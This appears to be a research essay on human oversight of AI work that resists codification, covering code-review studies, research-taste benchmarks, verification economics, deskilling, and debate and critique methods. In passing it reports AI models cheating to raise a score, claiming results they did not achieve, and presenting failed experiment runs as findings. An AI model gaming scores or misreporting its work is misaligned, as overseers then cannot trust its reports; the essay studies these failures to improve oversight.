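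That is probably too harsh on the maintainers. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements must have been over finishing touches. They also worked without their usual automatic checks. But the 47 patches can't show how often a maintainer would accept a bad patch, which is the more worrying mistake when an AI wrote it. METR also split the scikit-learn patches between that project's two maintainers, so the results don't show how often two maintainers would agree.

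### Which objections a rule could catch

The reasons for rejection are more informative about codifiability than the overall rates are. This table uses the categories from METR's 2025 study and counts the problems in the four patches that passed the tests. The last two columns give a rough judgement of how far written rules could help.

| Objection | Patches with the problem | What a written rule could catch | What it would probably miss |
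| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 of 4 | Nearly everything, with standard tools | Very little |
| Documentation | 3 of 4 | Missing entries | Explanations that confuse the reader |
| Too few tests | 4 of 4 | Code that no test runs | Tests that run the code but check nothing important |
| Wrong core behaviour | 1 of 4 | Any case that somebody thought to test | Cases nobody thought of |
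| Other quality problems | 2 of 4 | Very long functions, copied code | Code that will be hard to change later |

Ten of the 13 problems are in the first three rows, so a lot of what the tests missed was not tacit. The projects had standards for formatting and documentation, but the benchmark-style scoring left them out. METR had told the agent to run any formatting tools it found, yet three of the four patches had formatting or type problems. An overseer can catch that kind of failure by running the tools again.

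Fixing everything in those three rows would not have been enough, because nine of the 15 patches METR reviewed, including two of the four that passed, had other quality problems, such as being brittle or hard to read.

The emoji function falls in between. "Use the project's existing functions" is an easy rule to write, but a reviewer can apply it only if they know the project already has a function for counting characters. A maintainer knows this from working on the code. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge. A reviewer with a good search tool could probably find the function too.

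In the 2026 study, maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Running a project's full tests would catch many of the patches that break other code. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more successful than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were working patches that were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5's patches were substantially lower in quality than those of the Anthropic models.

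As models get better at passing tests, maintainers may therefore spend more of their time on objections that are hard to codify. But Sonnet 4.5's improvement suggests that AI could address those objections too.

### Research that comes with a score

Some AI safety research also has an automatic score. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Chen and colleagues had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures. They measured how much of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score each method closed. They also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

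That comparison favors the agents, which could test an idea, see the score and try again. The study also compared the average of the agents' best ideas with the average human idea, though a laboratory would pick the best of its researchers' ideas too.

There was no manual for inventing these training methods, just as there is none for finding a proof, but an overseer who knows nothing about the methods can still see whether the score went up.

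AI can do badly at a task even when its results are easy to measure and oversee. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a machine learning technique as good as one that people had recently published, which the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An overseer who has the measured improvement can reject such a claim without following the research.

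Overseers are in a much worse position if the score measures the wrong thing. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three cases from Arcadia Impact. When researchers told models to raise a score, the models sometimes cheated brazenly, and it was hard to predict when. At other times, the models misunderstood the intent behind the task that the score was supposed to measure. Each run also produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon, and researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions.

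That is direct evidence about human oversight, though only from three cases. It suggests that people do badly when they can't rely on the score and have to use the log instead. The held-out benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study give some protection, because they would expose a method that only raised the target score.

Mistakes of this kind could be serious. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating alignment research could produce misleading safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Researchers might then trust a badly misaligned AI even if none of the agents doing the research had tried to deceive them.

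### Research that depends on taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean a sense, before anyone has results, of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. It is a standard example of tacit knowledge, and an overseer needs it to judge an AI's research proposals.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests AI models' research taste with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the model has to identify the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced human researchers.

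With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done barely better than chance.

The 60% is a measurement of an AI grader. For human oversight, the 77% matters more.

### How much to trust the 77%

The figure is an estimate of how well experienced researchers agree about these pairs, and it depends on how Baig and colleagues built the benchmark. Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The team then kept only the labels about which the researchers reported "strong" confidence.

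Because the figure counts only confident judgments, it is a poor guide to ordinary decisions. A funding agency, for example, also has to decide on proposals that leave its reviewers unsure. Suppose researchers agree on 77% of the pairs they feel strongly about and 55% of the rest. If they feel strongly about a third of all pairs, they agree on only about 62% overall.

The discussions are harder to interpret. If one researcher points out that a proposed experiment has no control group, the others have a good reason to change their scores. But they may also change their scores because a colleague sounded confident, which raises agreement too, without improving accuracy.

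More fundamentally, the labels record which proposal people preferred, not which one led to better research, so the 77% doesn't show how often an overseer's verdicts would be right.

On the other hand, people might do better with more time. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* on the LessWrong forum worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. The commenter also thought that Fable 5 used very little computation and had no web search. If so, neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance to form a considered opinion.

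The filtering and discussion could easily explain why the 77% agreement is higher than the 71% among GDPval's experts, who were judging work with mostly clear instructions. The two figures therefore don't show that people agree more about research taste than about ordinary professional documents.

### Epoch grades AI on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tested models on work its own staff do. The first round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders applied the standards they use for human colleagues' work. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

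Epoch published another round in November, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The difference was obvious to the people reading the work, but the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A model can score 82% and still produce work that usually needs fixing. If a task has ten criteria and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 65%, it meets all ten about 1% of the time.

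In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra reported the empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do, rather than as a flaw in the set-up. A benchmark that checked only whether the experiment ran and the percentages added up could have given the work full marks.

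In another, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style and asked for a chart. The model's chart had too much information to read easily, while Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple one. In the November round, graders also noticed that models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. The models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests they may be unreliable graders.

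A rule could have caught the failed experiment: before interpreting any results, count the runs that returned no answer. That rule is easy to write once somebody has made the mistake. A rule against cluttered charts is harder to write because, even if Epoch limited the number of lines on a chart, someone would still have to decide which lines the reader needs.

Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. This supports a link between codifiability and AI performance, but it doesn't show that the graders judged the clearly defined tasks more accurately. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the average score leaves out some routine work that AI can already do.

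### What else differs between the tasks

METR's comparison is the cleanest of these because the tests and the maintainers judged the same patches. It shows convincingly that passing a codified check is not enough to satisfy an expert, but it doesn't explain why the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments is so large.

Task length is one possible reason. In METR's 2026 study, the human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, and maintainers accepted about two in five (unadjusted) of the AI patches that passed the tests. In the 2025 study, the human solutions averaged over 500 lines, and reviewers would have merged none of the four AI patches that passed. A longer patch gives reviewers more to object to, so a long task could look less codifiable than a short one even if each line were equally easy to judge. However, the studies used different models and reviewers,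 and four patches is a very small sample.

METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to half. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes using the tests and 8 minutes using the maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are unreliable because the benchmark has few long tasks.

A passed test may be weaker evidence of quality when an AI wrote the code, because of how developers train models. METR's 2025 study suggests that reinforcement learning on automatic checks may make AI better at what those checks measure than at everything else. Consistent with this, maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, all of which pass the tests, but only about 39% of the AI patches that passed. However, the projects had already approved all the human patches, and people can usually revise their code after feedback, whereas the AI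 had one attempt. Developers could also train models on maintainers' verdicts, which might shrink the gap without making good code easier to define.

The two research results differ in far more ways. Chen and colleagues' agents produced training methods, could run experiments and learn from the scores, and were judged on a benchmark. The models in TASTE chose between other people's proposals and were judged against people's preferences, and Fable 5 had to answer from the text. The contrast fits the idea that AI does better when results are measurable, but it can't isolate the effect of codifiability, because neither task came with a written procedure.

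Researchers could test human oversight much better by combining the two studies. They could show experienced researchers pairs of the agents' proposed training methods, ask which would reduce deception more, and check the answers against the measured results. The judgement would take as much taste as the one in TASTE, where the experts' answers could not be checked.

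## What the overseer has to know, and what checking costs

How easy a task is to oversee depends on who is overseeing it as well as on the task. Experienced AI researchers might be able to tell which of two training methods will reduce deception more, while an accountant could only guess. But the accountant would probably be better than the researchers at finding a mistake in a payroll.

Ouchi's table allowed for this, because one of its two conditions is what the overseer knows. *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations* (Kirsch, 1996) tested whether that knowledge matters in practice. It used survey responses from 96 people involved in 32 projects to develop information systems. Each project had a sponsor, who wanted the system built but might know little about building one.

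How much a sponsor controlled developers' behaviour depended on the combination of how closely that behaviour was monitored and how much the sponsor knew about systems development. That makes sense, because monitoring helps most when the overseer already understands the task. The sponsor's knowledge also helped explain how far developers managed themselves, but not outcome control, which depended on monitoring and on whether the results could be measured. Kirsch found no relationship between any of these factors and clan control.

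The 96 answers are not independent, because each project had about three respondents. Like Eisenhardt's shops, the projects show which kind of control people used, but not how often their judgments were right.

### Talking about the work and doing it

Many overseers of AI will know something about the work without being able to do all of it. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as its practitioners do. People who do the work have both. A few outsiders, such as sociologists and specialist journalists, acquire only interactional expertise, by talking with practitioners for years.

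It involves much more than vocabulary. In 2000 Collins, who is not a physicist, argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, and that the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a set-up the full-size instrument would need to get enough light. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the new set-up could add noise the prototype had never shown, but he regarded this as a tedious technical matter and not a fundamental one.

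Collins found an untested assumption in an expert's argument without being able to do the calculations. Overseers of AI often need to do the same. However, Collins had help, because he drew on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist.

Collins and Evans argue that reviewers need interactional expertise to assess papers and grant applications, because they often judge work they don't do themselves. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, add that this expertise gives people enough understanding to make sound technical judgements, and cite technical managers and sports coaches as examples. If so, a programme officer who had spent years among physicists could oversee an AI's funding recommendations without having run an experiment.

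### Marking answers about gravitational waves

Researchers test for interactional expertise with an imitation game, in which an outsider answers questions as if they were a practitioner. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes two games he took part in. In the earlier one, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to identify who was who. Seven couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist. The conditions favoured Collins, because the rules banned mathematical questions and the organisers edited the answers to remove stylistic clues.

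The later game, in 2015, says more about oversight because it also tested who could mark the answers. Nine people answered eight questions, and markers gave each answer from one to four points, so the maximum was 32. The table gives average totals:

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew his work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
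| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 11 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists marked their colleagues and the social scientists ten points apart. Collins marked them twelve points apart, while the markers with no background in the subject saw no difference. Two physicists from other fields marked the answers later. One separated the specialists from everyone else, but the other's marks were close to random, so a physics degree did not guarantee that a marker could identify the specialists.

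This is rare direct evidence about human markers, and it suggests that interactional expertise can be enough to judge written answers. But there were very few markers, and Collins is an unusual case because for about ten years he had spent more time with these physicists than with any other group, including other sociologists.

Collins's expertise had also begun to fade. One question asked why a future detector should be underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape the gravitational pull of air moving in the wind, and that the physicists had got it wrong. His answer had been right a decade earlier, but researchers had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem. An overseer who left hands-on work ten years ago could reject an AI's correct answer in the same way.

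Collins felt more strongly the loss of another skill, knowing whom to take seriously. When a candidate signal appeared in September 2015, he knew only about 20 of the 45 people whose early emails he had kept. He guesses that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. This skill is much less useful for overseeing AI, because the same model may write both the good recommendations and the bad ones.

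### Where fluency runs out

A larger experiment is less favourable to interactional expertise. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Three groups of judges then decided which descriptions were genuine. One group was sighted mobility specialists, who work in the education and rehabilitation of blind people and had 13 years' experience on average.

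Arsal and colleagues report a measure of how well judges separated genuine from fake descriptions. For a judge with no bias towards either answer, it implies roughly these rates of correct verdicts, where guessing would give 50%:

| Judges | Is this person really blind? | Is this person really sighted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 46 blind people | 68% | 55% |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 63% | 58% |
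| 136 other sighted people | 59% | 63% |

The specialists scored between the other two groups at recognising blind people's descriptions, as the theory predicts, but their lead over other sighted people was not statistically significant. The last column is harder to reconcile with the theory. Blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, so they should be able to pass as sighted, but sighted judges identified them more often than chance. Blind judges did not do clearly better than chance.

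Length may have helped judges spot some of the fakes in the first column, since genuine descriptions by blind people averaged 338 words and the imitations 184. It can't explain much of the last column, where the lengths were similar. Judges in general also tended to accept descriptions as genuine, which would be worrying in an overseer.

Whether fluency is enough to judge an AI's work probably depends on where the mistakes are. A fluent outsider may notice that a proposal leaves out a well-known objection, but not that its statistical analysis divides by the wrong number. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, similarly distinguishes quick, bounded checks from checks that take nearly as much competence as the work itself. A student can check an AI's solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but needs to know a lot about modelling epidemics to check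 whether the equation was a sensible model of one. Osano's rule is that students should delegate only as much as they can independently verify.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that people without specialist knowledge cannot reliably tell whether an AI's health advice is clinically appropriate. A good manual can reduce how much an overseer needs to know. A newcomer with the payroll manual, for example, could redo a payslip and compare the results. Codifiability may therefore affect how many people can oversee a task more than how accurately the best overseers can check it.

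### The cost of automating and the cost of verifying

Even an overseer who knows enough may be too expensive. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this as a race between two costs:

cost to automate = information the task requires / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience

More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate, but the cost of verifying the work depends on the people checking it and on how long a mistake takes to show up, which may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count that delay as a cost even if reading the AI's work takes only an hour, because the reviewer remains responsible for the outcome. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the result.

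In the model, firms automate a task when doing so costs less than a human's wage, and people can afford to verify it when that costs less than a fixed budget. This gives four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: preparing a payroll; finding a formal proof | Runaway risk zone: choosing research proposals |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: running a research laboratory |

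The examples are not from the paper, although it does describe mathematical proofs as easy to verify and venture capital as impractical to verify. Finding a hard proof was in the artisan zone until recently, when AI became good at mathematics. This change did not require the know-how for finding proofs to become more codified. Choosing research proposals is in the risk zone because an AI can rank 200 of them in minutes, but the research takes years to produce results.

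Catalini and colleagues separate verification from codification. They argue that an AI can do a task safely even if the task would be impossibly expensive to specify in full, as long as people can verify the result. Codifiability doesn't appear in their formula for the cost to verify. Their model therefore assumes that the codifiability hypothesis is false, so it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is false in the world.

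Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can cheaply do minus the share that people can afford to verify. This measure can be misleading. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to verify 60%, but only 40% are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet 20% of tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that this unverified share drives the risk.

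### Two reviewers for one AI

The formula also leaves out how often the overseer is right, which can matter more than the wage. Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no recommendations on research proposals, 10% of them are wrong, and each wrong decision wastes $50,000. The funding agency can have either an administrator or an experienced scientist spend three hours checking each one:

| | Administrator | Scientist |
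| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of three hours | $150 (at $50 an hour) | $450 (at $150 an hour) |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 60% | 80% |
| Right recommendations overruled | 10% | 3% |
| Expected loss avoided | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected loss caused | $4,500 | $1,350 |
| Net benefit per recommendation | −$1,650 | $2,200 |

The AI's recommendations are right 90% of the time. The administrator catches most of the wrong ones but also overrules a tenth of the right ones. Because right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones, the administrator introduces more errors than they correct, and the final decisions are right 87% of the time.

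If the AI improves until only 2% of its recommendations are wrong, having the scientist review them loses money too. Per recommendation, the scientist now saves $800 by catching mistakes but loses $1,470 by overruling good advice. The agency could reduce the loss by treating a disagreement as a reason to get a second opinion. With research proposals, though, it would struggle to detect the problem, because nobody can measure most of the figures in the table.

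Who bears the loss also matters. If the agency bears only a tenth of the cost of a bad decision, it loses $185 per recommendation by hiring the scientist in the original example, even though the check is worth $2,200 to society. Catalini and colleagues similarly expect firms to pay for expert verification where the law makes failure expensive, as in healthcare and finance, and to skip it where the harm is spread thinly.

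### What the model assumes

Several of the paper's striking conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. For example, AI becomes able to do every task cheaply as computing power grows without limit, because the formula divides by computing power. The formula doesn't allow for tasks that more computing power would not help with.

Whether experience makes checking cheaper depends on how wages are modeled. In the core model, wages are fixed, so a more experienced overseer always costs less per check. In an extension, wages rise faster than experience, so a more experienced overseer costs more. For example, if an expert with twice the experience checks a memo in one hour instead of two but earns $141 an hour instead of $50, the check costs $141 instead of $100.

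Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems share blind spots. This is plausible, but they assume a large penalty for it in their model rather than deriving one. Experiments would be needed to measure its actual size.

The prediction with the most direct bearing on human oversight is that experience will run down. In the simplified model, it settles at

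experience = (share of time on routine work + share of time on simulated practice) / rate at which skill fades

Suppose junior staff spend 50% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice. If AI cuts the routine work to 10% and nothing replaces it, their experience eventually falls to a third of its former level, and with fixed wages the cost to verify triples. To prevent this, they would have to spend 50% of their time on practice.

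In this equation, time spent checking an AI's work adds nothing to experience, which is a strong assumption. A junior accountant who reviews 50 AI-prepared tax returns a week, and soon finds out which ones had mistakes, would surely learn something. If reviewing taught people as much as doing the work, the predicted decline would disappear.

### Fewer juniors and rusty experts

Catalini and colleagues use the term "missing junior loop" for the loss of routine work that trains beginners. According to Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, their paper cites research in which employment among younger workers in AI-exposed roles had fallen by around 16%. This is consistent with a shrinking supply of future overseers, but it measures jobs, not skill, and employers may also have cut junior jobs for other reasons.

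Experts who already have the skill may lose it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and raises the question of when the lawyer would lose the ability to spot a strategic omission. This differs from complacency because a lawyer who has lost the skill would miss the omission even when paying attention.

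The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some hospitals use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced this AI. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

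That is a large drop in a measure that matters to patients, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors. However, the study did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so the patients may have differed, or detection may have varied with the season or already been falling. The review's search found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

A longer Norwegian trial did not find one. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

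| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once they no longer had it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had used it, after adjustment for differences between patients. This trial was not randomised either, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

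A moderate loss of skill would be compatible with both studies, so they conflict less than their headline results suggest. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31%, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegians, the plausible range for polyps runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The two results are not directly comparable, because one study counted adenomas and the other counted polyps.

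Both studies tested how well doctors find growths unaided, not how accurately they oversee AI. The two are related, because an overseer has to notice what the AI has missed, but a doctor might become slower to spot growths and still be good at judging whether a highlighted patch is one. Reading bowel images is also a perceptual skill with fairly quick feedback, so these results are weak evidence about lawyers or programme officers.

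### Whether AI could train better overseers

AI could also make overseers more skilled. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

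Catalini and colleagues expect AI to generate personalised simulations that teach people faster than waiting for instructive cases at work. AI explanations could also help experienced people keep their knowledge current. Collins thought a short conversation could have corrected his outdated technical knowledge, and an AI could now provide one at any time.

Calculators are an encouraging precedent because, on the whole, they did not ruin mathematical competence as people had feared. Osano accepts the precedent but argues that it depended on two conditions. Students learned the basics before they used calculators for arithmetic, and a calculator could do nothing beyond arithmetic, so they still had to learn everything else. Generative AI, by contrast, offers plausible answers at every level. Its answers can also sound confident but be wrong in ways a beginner cannot detect, and a clear step-by-step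 explanation makes the mistake more persuasive.

Osano therefore recommends that students do a kind of work themselves before they delegate it, but leaves open whether the need to do so is a real limit on learning or a product of how universities have taught mathematics. For people already at work, the World Economic Forum essay proposes regular practice without AI, as pilots do without the autopilot. That would reduce output somewhat, but it might preserve skill whether or not the Polish result holds up.

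Simulated practice is likely to work best for tasks that are already fairly easy to oversee. In a week, a trainee payroll clerk could review 500 payslips with planted errors and find out at once which errors they had missed. A trainee programme officer could practise on old proposals, but the feedback would be much less reliable. Catalini and colleagues point out that simulated practice is also limited because developers could use a perfect simulation of a task to train an AI to do it.

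## Scalable oversight on work that resists explanation

Practice makes people better at judging a whole type of work. Scalable oversight tries to help with the piece of work in front of them, usually by having an AI say something about it. Suppose a programme officer must decide whether to accept an AI's recommendation to fund a research proposal. Four methods could help:

| Method | What goes in | What the human does | What comes out | What the task must supply |
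| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written critique | The recommendation and a list of its alleged faults | Checks each fault | A decision to accept, reject or correct | Faults that someone can point at |
| Splitting into parts | Smaller questions, each with an AI's answer | Judges the answers, or a sample of them | A verdict assembled from the parts | Parts that people can judge separately and recombine |
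| Debate | Two AIs' arguments for opposite answers | Decides which side is right | A winner | Reasons a judge can weigh, ideally with quotable evidence |
| Open consultation | One AI's own answer and its reasons | Questions the AI or looks things up | The human's answer, often with a probability | Claims the human can probe |

Each method turns a hard judgement into explicit claims that the overseer can examine. That should work well if the claims include whatever the judgement depends on. But an expert's verdict may rest on something nobody has put into words, like the gravitational-wave physicists' sense that a paper was a typical cranky attack on relativity. An AI can't quote that sense or split it into parts, and if it tries to argue for it, it may come up with plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the verdict. So all four methods should get weaker as work gets harder to explain,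 even though that is when people most need the help.

This argument leaves out the difference between pointing at a flaw and defining it. A designer who couldn't write a rule against cluttered charts may agree at once when an AI suggests that readers don't need three of the eight lines. The AI only has to draw attention to the right place, and the designer can then use tacit knowledge to judge the flaw, much as Polanyi's witness could pick out a face without being able to describe it. If that is right, critiques should work better than debates for overseeing uncodified work, because the judge in a debate has to weigh reasons.

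### What a critique can point at

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) briefly reviews experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code. The critiques also described problems that weren't there.

The human study closest to uncodified expert work is about teaching. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as how well the examples work and whether the pace suits the intended student. They rated each quality first alone and then after seeing an AI's score and reasons. Agreement between the raters was modest at first (0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and rose to 0.50 with the AI's help.

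Their average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. Some of that improvement is doubtful, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. When the references were built only from the raters' blind scores, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Nobody rated the videos twice without the AI, so practice could also explain part of the improvement.

Dong and colleagues also replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. This directly measures how accurately the raters oversaw an AI reviewer. The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They seldom changed their own scores whether the AI was right or wrong, so they rarely adopted its errors but also made little use of its correct scores.

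The AI's clearest success in the study was catching an error in a video about cell division, which placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation. But the correct phase is a textbook fact, and one rater had admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge it. The AI was least accurate on qualities that depend on the picture. The researchers also discarded planted errors where the experts had no clear consensus, so the test left out the cases that would be hardest to codify. The study doesn't settle whether a critique can help people recognise a flaw they couldn't define.

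Omissions are hard for critics to catch because there is no sentence to point at. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all information Litvak had deleted. To notice such a gap, a reader has to know what that kind of paper should contain. No human judged the critiques, and Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored very well by objecting to every paragraph.

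Elasky and colleagues studied what makes a critique useful, but they used AI judges and tested them on code and logic puzzles that a program can mark. Having a critic briefly debate the AI that wrote the answer made the judge's verdicts more accurate for three of five pairs of models. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarising it.

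The trouble with uncodified work probably arises when the judge has to check an objection. If a critic says a program fails when the input is zero, the judge can run it with zero. The judge has no such test for the objection that a proposal lacks originality, and can only share the impression or not. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to this kind of work.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

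A payslip splits into hours, pay rate and deductions, and arithmetic combines them into net pay. A funding decision is harder to split. The officer could ask whether the budget covers the staff, whether anyone has already run the experiment, and whether the result would matter, but the last question is nearly as hard as deciding whether to fund the project.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* grants that splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. How often that holds for the hard parts of research is an open question. Recombining the parts can also be difficult, because uncertainties about different parts may be connected.

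Suppose ten studies find no evidence of hidden goals in a new AI, and each had a 30% chance of missing such goals if they existed. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss them is about six in a million (0.3^10). But suppose the studies all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all ten would miss the goals if it were. The chance is then at least 5%. An overseer could check every study correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

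Several people can also split the judging. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks beyond any single expert, and uses experts who can only say which answer is wrong. A heart specialist, for example, may be sure that a patient's problem isn't the heart without knowing what it is.

Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, each equally likely to be chosen. A wrong answer from the AI will match the ruled-out diagnosis a third of the time, so if the AI gives the ruled-out diagnosis in 5% of cases, it must be wrong in about 15%. The specialists don't have to explain their choices, so this method can use tacit recognition. But it needs a fixed list of answers with exactly one correct, and it estimates the AI's average accuracy without showing which of the AI's remaining answers are wrong.

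### Early experiments with debate and consultation

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honest debaters would tend to win.

Many early experiments used reading-comprehension questions about long stories. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), short debates did not help human judges in 2022, but in 2023 debate beat consultancy (where a single adviser argues for one answer) when the debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used a similar set-up with AI debaters and found that human judges did better than AI judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive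 made the judges more accurate.

In later experiments, when AI judges could see all the material, debate showed no consistent advantage over letting the judges answer directly. Much of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters supplying evidence the judges lacked.

Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat. The experimenters told the adviser which answer to defend and made it the wrong one half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right 50% of the time. A real AI normally gives the answer it thinks is correct. In open consultation the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so if it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees will be too. An oversight method has to beat that score to improve on the AI's own accuracy.

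In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with an AI answered hard questions better than the people or the AI did alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they went beyond one exchange with the AI. That suggests a simple strategy of giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the AI's.

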